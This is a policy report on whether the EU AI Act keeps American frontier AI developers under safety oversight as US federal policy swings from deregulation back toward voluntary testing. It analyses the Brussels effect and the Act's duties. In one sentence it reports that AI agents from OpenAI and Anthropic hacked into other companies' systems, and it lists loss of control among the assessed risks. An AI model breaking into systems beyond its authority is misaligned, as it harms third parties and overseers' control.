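# Foreign AI Regulation as a Check on American Deregulation: The EU AI Act and Frontier Developers

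## Two claims about European rules and American reversals

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, binds companies that offer AI on the European market, wherever they are based. The American companies that build the most capable AI models sell in Europe, so they answer to European authorities as well as to their own government. American federal policy has changed course more than once since 2023. In October 2023, President Joe Biden imposed reporting duties on these companies by executive order. President Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, opposed new rules for more than a year, and then began to ask the same companies for voluntary testing and audits.

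Oversight ends faster than it begins, which is the problem behind this history. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order. That order had given the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. It had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, 270 days to write guidance on testing. Legislation takes longer still. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on the most capable models until August 2026.

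This asymmetry is easy to overstate, because a new president could also reissue Biden's order in a day. Developing test methods and finding people who know how to use them takes longer, and a rule needs an act of Congress to survive the next change of president. Still, a rule that Washington cannot revoke might make the system more stable, and this idea leads to two separate claims.

The **persistence claim** is that foreign rules keep frontier developers under oversight obligations when their home government withdraws its own. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. If the claim is right, a developer that must assess a model's dangers for European regulators will keep doing so after the American duty disappears. The claim would be weakened if developers kept their strongest models out of Europe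 and sold them elsewhere. Differentiation, which means offering one version of a product or practice that meets EU rules and another version elsewhere that does not, would also weaken it. The Europeans might also relax their rules or not enforce them.

The claim can also fail if companies would have done the safety work without the law, because their work would then be poor evidence that the law keeps it in place. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that twenty leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That was more than a year before any European duty on their models applied.

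The **rebuilding claim** is that compliance systems companies build for foreign rules make domestic oversight easier to restore. If Congress or a later president again wants reports on dangerous capabilities, a developer that already writes such reports for European regulators can adapt them. Biden's order shows how a government without its own standards might start with records companies already have. Until NIST finished its testing guidance, developers had to hand over the results of any relevant tests they had already run, on subjects including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

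The rebuilding claim would be weaker if American rules required different information, because companies would then have to build a second system. It would also be weaker if the government caused most of the delay, because companies' filings in Brussels do not train American inspectors. Evidence for the persistence claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the rebuilding claim. It may even count against it, since legislators who believe Europe is already handling the matter have less reason to act.

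Both claims draw on the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply EU requirements outside the EU because a single worldwide practice is more profitable than separate ones. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments adopt laws modeled on the EU's.

### The AI Act and the bodies around it

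The AI Act has two tracks. One sorts AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, by risk, and the other sorts general-purpose AI models by capability. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples of general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk on the systems track. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The other two cover systems with limited risk and systems with little or no risk.

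The Act's rules for general-purpose models matter most for frontier developers. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain them. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, added them during the negotiations. The top tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks, among other duties.

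The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Commission created it by a decision of January 2024, and it became officially operational on 2 August 2025, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Code of Practice, a voluntary document also from 2025, sets out how providers of these models can show compliance. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, a technical standard with official standing in EU law. But the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption that the company complies. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

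The law applies in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Parliament's briefing, except the deadline for older models, which comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original eight bans |
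| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
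| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request for information.

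Some of the later dates in the table come from an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, that postponed the high-risk rules. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that companies would need. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. It also enlarged the AI Office's authority over systems that a company builds on its own group's models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Europeans do revise their rules under strain, so a rule that Washington cannot revoke is not necessarily permanent, but this revision left the duties that bind frontier developers in place.

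### American federal policy, 2023 to 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans and how they secured training. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these requirements covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

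Three days after the revocation of January 2025, Trump signed a further order to remove what he saw as barriers to American leadership in AI. The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July, together with three executive orders on federal purchases of language models, faster construction of data centres, and exports, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The plan recommended that federal agencies limit AI funding for states whose rules might hinder it. But CSIS notes that the plan also called for an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and for government work on the national security risks of frontier models, though few details of implementation have emerged.

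That left the states, which had continued to pass AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025 but dropped it. California then enacted a law on frontier models in September, and New York's governor signed another in December. On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and bar the states concerned from part of a federal broadband fund. The stated aim was to replace fifty state standards with a "minimally burdensome" national one. These measures can put pressure on California, which depends on federal money and is subject to federal courts, but not on the European Commission.

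One provision of the December order, however, directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. So even at the height of deregulation, the administration had not ruled out a single federal disclosure rule.

The American reversal came in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable systems before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft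 and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was milder than Hassett had described. PBS News, in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), reported that he had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

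The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), nonetheless called the order a marked change from a largely hands-off approach. That seems a fair description of the administration's attitude, but it would overstate the change in legal duties. The public cannot easily judge the practice either, because in August the White House went through the resulting evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The administration was willing to use compulsion for some purposes, since an export directive in June also barred non-citizens from two Anthropic models.

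Public pressure grew over the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from accessing technical systems "in unintended ways", and Trump called the text "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead,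 project optimism and police yourselves."

Then, on 3 November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the early count in Mesa (2026), *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, they flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54 and won roughly 255 seats in the House. Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most votes, but that strong AI legislation now looks much more likely. Franzen (2026) observes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the new majorities can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. They cannot make law over a presidential veto on their own, because an override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. Trump has two years left in office.

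### What the swing can test

Federal policy thus moved sharply towards deregulation and then partway back, through voluntary measures. Trump has not restored the reporting duties of Biden's Order 14110. Trump's June order and the Accord are as easy to abandon as Biden's order was.

This is close to the situation the persistence claim describes, but the European dates make the test less clean. Between January and August 2025, neither Biden's duties nor the European duties on general-purpose models applied, so neither bound developers, though developers may have acted in anticipation of legal requirements. For the following year, the European duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Enforceable European rules have coexisted with a purely voluntary federal policy only since August 2026, and by then the federal government was already becoming more open to oversight. State laws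 complicate the test further, because a developer that still publishes a safety framework (its document on how it assesses severe risks, what safeguards it applies and when it will not deploy) may be doing so as much because of California's law as because of the European rules.

The rebuilding claim has been tested less. No mandatory federal oversight has returned, so nobody can yet compare the difficulty of restoring it with that of creating it. The Accord and the new Congress provide early hints at most.

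### The kinds of evidence

Because the direct test is short, this report also relies heavily on other evidence. Economic theory identifies the conditions under which a company gains by applying one market's rules everywhere, but whether AI meets them is an empirical question. The persistence claim can extend no further than the text of the AI Act, because a developer isn't bound by a duty that doesn't apply to its model. This limit matters most for internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company without releasing it to customers.

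Statistical studies of the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, come closest to measuring the effects of regulation, because researchers could observe many companies before and after the change and compare them with others that the law did not cover. But a rule about personal data may be a poor guide to rules about dangerous capabilities. Company documents and release decisions are more direct evidence of how AI developers behave, but they seldom reveal a company's reasons. The Commission's first months of enforcement show whether it uses its powers, and the political record shows how far European governments keep to their position when the US government objects.

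Climate reporting, anti-bribery law and the global minimum tax have longer histories, in which the United States has sometimes led and sometimes withdrawn. If they resemble AI regulation closely enough, they can show patterns that a few months of AI enforcement cannot. Cost data bear mainly on the rebuilding claim. The key figure is the share of fixed cost, which a company pays once to build a compliance system, relative to variable cost, which grows with each model, market or sale. Only fixed spending leaves something a later American rule could use.

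## Economic theory: when a company applies one market's rules everywhere

A company that has paid to meet a European rule can sell the European version everywhere, or it can build a second version without the European features for other markets. If the US government has withdrawn its own rule, federal law allows an American developer to do either for its American customers. The persistence claim therefore depends largely on which choice is more profitable.

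Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect names five conditions that make companies more likely to apply European rules everywhere. The market is large, the regulator is capable, and the rules are stricter than elsewhere. The rules also cover inelastic targets, meaning business that cannot easily move out of their reach, and production is indivisible, meaning separate versions for separate markets would cost too much. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted these conditions to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal. It treats the effect as a matter of degree, so some rules in a law may spread without others.

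### Bradford's conditions in frontier AI

The absolute size of the European market determines whether it is worth staying in, and its size relative to other markets affects whether the European version of a product is worth selling everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and the Commission put it at about 22%, but both figures predate ChatGPT.

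Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a newer upper bound on the EU's share of one developer's revenue. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), and the EU accounts for only part of that third. That part could still be a lot of money. Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports half-year revenue of $16.3 billion. If the EU made up only a third of foreign sales, which is a guess, it would have brought in about $1.8 billion in those six months.

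Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them. Siegmann and Anderljung had doubts about the expertise, because the Commission's draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for a large dataset. They were less doubtful about the power to punish. At Anthropic's half-year rate of sales, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models, 3% of annual turnover, would be nearly $1 billion. They also worried about staffing, because the Commission expected national authorities to hire only 1 to 25 extra people per member state. This worry applies less directly to frontier developers, who answer to the AI Office rather than to 27 national regulators.

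European rules can change behaviour abroad only if they require something that other governments do not. This strictness condition is easily met while American federal policy is voluntary, and each American repeal widens the gap between the two sets of rules. However, a wider gap also means that a company saves more by treating its American customers differently, which limits how much the gap supports the persistence claim.

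European demand is fairly inelastic. Consumers will not leave the EU to use an unregulated chatbot, and a developer cannot avoid the Act by moving its offices, because the Act covers products sold in Europe. Some business customers could put new operations elsewhere, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected few to move existing ones. The persistence claim depends on demand outside the EU, which is more elastic because an American who finds the European version slower or more restrictive can switch to a rival's product.

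Siegmann and Anderljung add the condition that companies sell across borders. EU rules on chemicals spread because chemical companies trade worldwide, whereas EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell regionally. Frontier AI, like chemicals, is sold worldwide. It also has few producers, and a handful of companies can settle on a common approach more easily than hundreds can. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

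The last condition, indivisibility, is the hardest to judge. Training a frontier model is expensive, which favours a single model for the whole world. But a chatbot built on that model can easily show German users a notice that American users don't see.

### Stay or leave, then unify or differentiate

Siegmann and Anderljung turn the conditions into two decisions. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU market under the new rule. If it stays, it must produce a compliant version of its product and then decide whether to sell that version everywhere (unify) or keep a non-compliant version for other markets (differentiate).

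In symbols, the company unifies when:

**R − V > R′ − V′ − F′ − D**

All of these terms refer to business outside the EU:

- R is revenue from the compliant version, and V is the variable cost of complying there.
- R′ and V′ are the same quantities for a non-compliant version.
- F′ is the extra fixed cost of making a separate version meet other countries' laws.
- D is the duplication cost of maintaining two versions, such as a second training run or a second set of engineers.

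The fixed cost of meeting the European rule does not affect whether a company that stays in Europe applies the rule elsewhere, because the company has to pay that cost either way. A high fixed cost may, however, drive a company out of Europe.

Rearranging the terms makes the choice easier to see:

**D + F′ > (R′ − R) + (V − V′)**

The left side is the cost of a second version, and the right side is the savings from it. The illustrative numbers below compare a rule that changes how a company trains its model with one that changes only a notice or a setting.

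| | Rule that changes training | Rule that changes a notice or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost outside the EU by complying there | $100m | $100m |
| Variable cost of complying there | $20m | $20m |
| Total cost of unifying | $120m | $120m |
| Cost of keeping a second version | $500m | $5m |
| More profitable choice | Unify, by $380m | Differentiate, by $115m |

Complying outside the EU costs $120 million in both columns. A company that maximises profit compares that cost with the cost of its alternative. It accepts the $120 million for the training rule only because a second model would cost more. It would not spend the same amount on the notice, because the alternative there costs $5 million. The $120 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's half-year revenue, but that doesn't make the company more willing to spend it.

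The company breaks even if a second version costs $120 million, but that threshold changes as the business grows. If sales outside the EU grew fivefold and the losses grew in proportion, unifying would cost $600 million, and a $500 million second model would become worthwhile. But training costs have been rising too. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, and report that the computing used for leading models had doubled about every six months since around 2010. In theory, then, growth could favour either one version or two.

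In practice, companies make the two decisions together, as Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge. In the example, staying in Europe under the training rule costs the company $120 million of profit elsewhere, in addition to the fixed cost of complying. Under the notice rule, it costs only another $5 million. So the rules that companies are most likely to apply everywhere also give them the most reason to leave Europe.

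A large developer is unlikely to abandon the whole European market over such sums. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reached the same conclusion in *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), though it expected some smaller companies might leave. But a developer can also decide separately for each model, and a model with few potential European customers might not be worth releasing there.

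### Which duties survive an American repeal

Suppose the United States had the same two rules as the EU and then repealed them. Before the repeal, the company could not legally sell a non-compliant version at home, so it had little to gain from making one. After the repeal, it could sell one. With the numbers above, it would still train one model to the European standard and offer that model to Americans, but it would stop showing them the notice.

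Repeal makes differentiation cheaper as well as legal, because F′ falls when a separate American version no longer has to satisfy an American law. But a company that sold one version under both laws would have to create the second from scratch, whereas a company already running two would be paying most of the duplication cost. The persistence claim is therefore stronger if the two sets of rules overlap for some years before the US repeals its own, which did not happen with Biden's order and the AI Act.

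A duty can be indivisible because a second version of the model would cost too much, as with the training rule, or because the duty concerns a single model that the company sells everywhere. Once a developer has tested that single model for European regulators, the model it sells to Americans has been tested too. Complying outside the EU then costs almost nothing more, so even a small duplication cost is enough to make the company follow one set of rules everywhere.

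The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of duty.

| Duty | What a separate American practice would need | Likely outcome after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights of a shared model | Weaker protection for copies of a model also sold in Europe | Survives |
| Evaluations and risk assessment of a shared model | Nothing, because the work is already done | Survives, but perhaps not before the American release |
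| Limits on training data | A second training run | Survives while retraining costs more than it earns |
| Tracking incidents and reviewing misuse | A process that leaves out American cases | May shrink |
| Filters and restricted features | A regional setting | Lapses if American customers dislike them |
| Notices and labels | A regional interface | Lapses unless customers value them |

The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, lists cybersecurity standards and incident tracking among the duties on which a company might save a little outside the EU, though it doubts that the savings would justify running two processes. Savings on security are plausible for a model sold only in America, but they make little sense for one also sold in Europe, because a thief who copies the weights from an American server has the model that Europeans use too.

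Europe's evaluation requirements are less certain to benefit Americans than they seem. A developer that has to test a model before selling it in Europe could release it in America first and finish the tests later. The Center for AI Policy identified such delays as the most likely reason for a company to separate its products, although it thought the incentive was weak. Siegmann and Anderljung also noted that developers might launch in other markets first. Staggering launch dates costs much less than building a second model. The model would still be evaluated, but Americans would lose the benefit of having this done before release.

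Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "forking" for the point in development at which two versions separate. The earlier the fork, the more work the company has to do twice. Tesla forked late when the EU tightened its driver-assistance rules, using a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI developer can also fork late for many safeguards, because it can add filters and usage limits to a finished model. It only needs to know roughly where its users are, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected that checking IP addresses would usually be enough.

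Companies are also less likely to extend duties that require staff to other markets. Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, and the number such a company needs grows almost in proportion to its number of users. If a developer needs human reviewers to investigate misuse, extending European levels of review to American users would be a large variable cost. A risk management system costs much less to extend. A study for the Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

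Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts follow a similar pattern. They thought requirements on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were reasonably likely to spread, and that risk management systems would spread in many cases. They expected bans to stay mostly in Europe, since a company can choose not to offer the banned product there. They also doubted that rules on credit scoring would spread, because that business was already regional.

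They thought some effect was likely for general-purpose models, but that it depended on whether the law covered these models and whether compliance required changes early in development. The final Act covers them, but only some of its duties require early changes. Limits on training data do, while testing and documentation can leave the trained model unchanged.

European tests may also have an effect in America that the inequality leaves out. If a developer discovers a danger while testing for Europe, an American court might later conclude that it knew the danger existed in America too. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that this risk could push a company to fix the problem everywhere. They add, more speculatively, that it could instead lead a company to separate its products so that European findings did not apply to American ones.

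### Where the assumptions are weak

The inequality assumes that a product that complies with EU law automatically complies with every other law, a large simplification that Siegmann and Anderljung state openly. The assumption is nearly harmless in the situation the persistence claim describes, where the American government repeals a rule and puts nothing in its place, because a European safety assessment cannot violate an American law that no longer exists.

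The assumption is much less safe for the rebuilding claim. A new American rule might require tests or records that European regulators do not, and the company would then have to do that work whichever version it sold. Worse, if one government banned what the other required, the company would have to sell a different version in each market, whatever the expense, or leave one of them.

Rules on matters other than safety can also conflict. China, India and Indonesia require companies to store or process some data inside the country, so companies already have to separate part of their operations. The proposed AI Act created another possible conflict by requiring the data behind high-risk systems to reflect the place where people would use them. Companies would have to build separate systems if regulators read this as a demand to train only on European data, but could keep one underlying model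 if regulators accepted some extra training on European data at the end.

American policy has so far differed from European rules more than it has directly conflicted with them. Mok notes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that Trump's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A developer can leave these subjects out of an American document and cover them in a European one without building a separate model for each market.

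The inequality also applies only if companies obey the rule inside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if enforcement is weak, a company may not comply even there, leaving no European practice to extend to other markets. The relevant cost is what a company expects to pay for ignoring the rule, which may be far below the maximum fine.

The revenue figures depend on what competitors do. In the example, the company loses $100 million by selling the European version outside the EU. If a rival drops its safeguards in America and attracts customers with a less restricted model, that loss might rise to $600 million. Unifying would then cost $620 million, and even a $500 million second model would be cheaper. One company's decision to differentiate can therefore push others to do the same. Alternatively, a small group of developers could all keep the European practice, so that none was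 at a disadvantage.

Customers may also prefer the compliant version, because they find it hard to judge an AI product's safety and may take European compliance as a sign of quality. A company that sells a lower-standard product abroad can damage its reputation, as Nestlé did when critics attacked it for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. Employees may object too. If these pressures are strong enough, R exceeds R′ and the company uses one version everywhere, even when a second would be cheap. But if customers would have demanded the practice anyway, the European rule may not be the reason the company keeps it.

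### The dispute over whether the theory fits AI

Bradford herself wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, replies that AI lacks some of the features that helped EU privacy law spread. Social networks and other internet platforms become more useful as more people join them, which makes them hard to leave and hard to divide by region. AI applications work more like plug-ins, and users can replace one model with another without much trouble. Crum therefore expects a fragmented market in which providers can easily adapt their applications to each country.

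Much of this argument concerns applications rather than the general-purpose models underneath them. A bank and a hospital may adapt the same model quite differently without its developer having to train two. Even for applications, the evidence is mixed. Crum cites medical technology as easy to differentiate, but Siegmann and Anderljung consider medical devices among the products most likely to show a Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung have the better argument because they explain why a second version would be expensive. Changing a device could force its manufacturer to repeat expensive safety studies, so manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide.

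Crum's point about switching is more damaging. If American customers can replace one model with another in an afternoon, a developer with restrictive safeguards could lose a lot of revenue after a repeal. This risk applies even to the most expensive general-purpose models. It mainly threatens the filters and refusals that customers notice every day, and is less of a threat to weight security and testing, which they hardly see.

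Crum proposes "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, as an alternative to the Brussels effect. In this theory, governments facing the same uncertain problem try different solutions and copy what seems to work, and no single government sets the standard. Crum thinks the AI Act fits the theory well because so much of it is procedural. The Act requires companies to assess and document risks but leaves many standards for later, and companies help write the codes that fill the gaps. Fines are likely only after a long exchange between the regulator and the company.

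This weakens the persistence claim in a way that the inequality does not capture. A developer might keep producing a risk assessment for every model while the assessments became less demanding. Crum's reading is more encouraging for the rebuilding claim. Congress could borrow a procedure that Europeans had already tried, even if American companies had stopped following it at home. But governments learn from one another only when they want to, so this kind of borrowing offers no protection while Washington is uninterested.

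Alex Engler, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2022, took a position between the two camps. By Crum's account, he expected the Act to have a global impact but thought companies would vary greatly in their ability to avoid its requirements or separate their European operations. He observed that many smartphone apps already vary by country. Siegmann and Anderljung report that he still expected international platforms such as LinkedIn to unify, because their algorithms would be expensive to split. His reasoning is close to that of the table above, in which the outcome depends on what a company would have to duplicate.

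Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, has political doubts about the Brussels effect. He argues that it is passive because it relies on the European market's appeal, while the United States and China actively compete through subsidies and export controls. Many countries now want their own language models, trained on their own languages and subject to their own data rules. French and German critics have also called the AI Act too burdensome for start-ups.

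These developments matter most for the de jure Brussels effect because they make other governments less likely to copy European law. They affect companies' choices mainly if they produce conflicting rules or lead the EU to weaken its own. Mok accepts that the size of the European market matters as much for AI as it did for earlier technologies.

The Center for AI Policy gives the most direct defence of the theory for general-purpose models. It argues that many of the Act's requirements affect what a developer does before or during training, so a company that wanted to avoid them outside Europe might have to train twice. It concluded that the EU would in effect regulate American developers if Congress remained deadlocked. This strong form of the persistence claim goes too far. Having to train twice is a good reason to expect limits on training data to spread, but not filters that a developer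 can switch off by region. The argument is also unnecessary for testing requirements when a developer uses the same model in every region.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised a different objection in 2024. According to Crum, they accept that the Act might become a global standard but doubt that this would be good. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, but it borrows its methods from product safety law, which was not designed to do so. Companies might therefore adopt the Act's procedures worldwide without the protection they are meant to provide. The objection is strongest for systems that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. It is weaker for frontier developers' duties on severe risks, because a model that helps someone build a weapon is much closer to an ordinary product safety problem.

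## What the AI Act requires of an American developer, and where its reach ends

Because the AI Act borrows its methods from product safety law, it gives developers duties for each general-purpose model they have on the European market. An American company can therefore owe the AI Office many duties for one model and none for another.

### The duties in the Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. Frontier models far exceed that compute threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

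A developer's first obligation, under Article 52, is to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers reserve computing power well before a large training run, so they can usually tell in advance and may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that developers may argue that a model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and reach, and the Act presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

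Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and training data. The developer must keep a technical file on the model's architecture, training methods, data sources, computing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. The developer must also give companies that build on the model a separate description of what the model can and cannot do.

The developer also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect opt-outs from data mining by authors and publishers. Recital 106 extends this duty to training that takes place outside the EU. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own. If developers follow Recital 106, American customers will also get a model whose training respected European opt-outs, because training a separate model for them would cost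 too much.

Finally, the developer must publish a summary of the training data. The Commission issued a template for the summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative keeps the technical file for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers who release a model's weights under a free licence need neither the technical file nor the representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

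Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The developer keeps most of these records until somebody asks for them. It sends the AI Office the notification and the incident reports without being asked, and it publishes the summary of training data. The Code of Practice adds to what the AI Office receives.

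### The Code's safety chapter

Article 55 is short and leaves words such as "adequate" undefined. The Code of Practice fills in the detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

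The safety chapter first requires a developer to write a safety framework before release and update it when risks change, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. For each model, the developer then identifies the risks, tests for them and compares the results with limits it set beforehand. If the risks exceed those limits, it may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them.

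Every assessment must cover four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could make sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

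Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. But the Code does not set an acceptable level for any risk, so two developers could follow the same procedure, choose different limits and both comply. A developer under commercial pressure could also loosen its limits without skipping a step. The AI Office would see the change, because the developer has to send it the framework, but it would then have to argue that the new limits were unreasonable.

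The rule on outside evaluators is a partial safeguard. Besides running its own tests, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. It can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if it looked early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The developer chooses the evaluators, so the process is more like a company hiring its own auditor than a government inspection. After release, though, the developer must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards.

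The developer records the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model reaches the European market. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable. Because a later American authority could use much of this information, the Model Report is one of the most useful records for the rebuilding claim.

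The Code also replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with deadlines for the first report of an incident. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and to appoint outside experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

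Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments.

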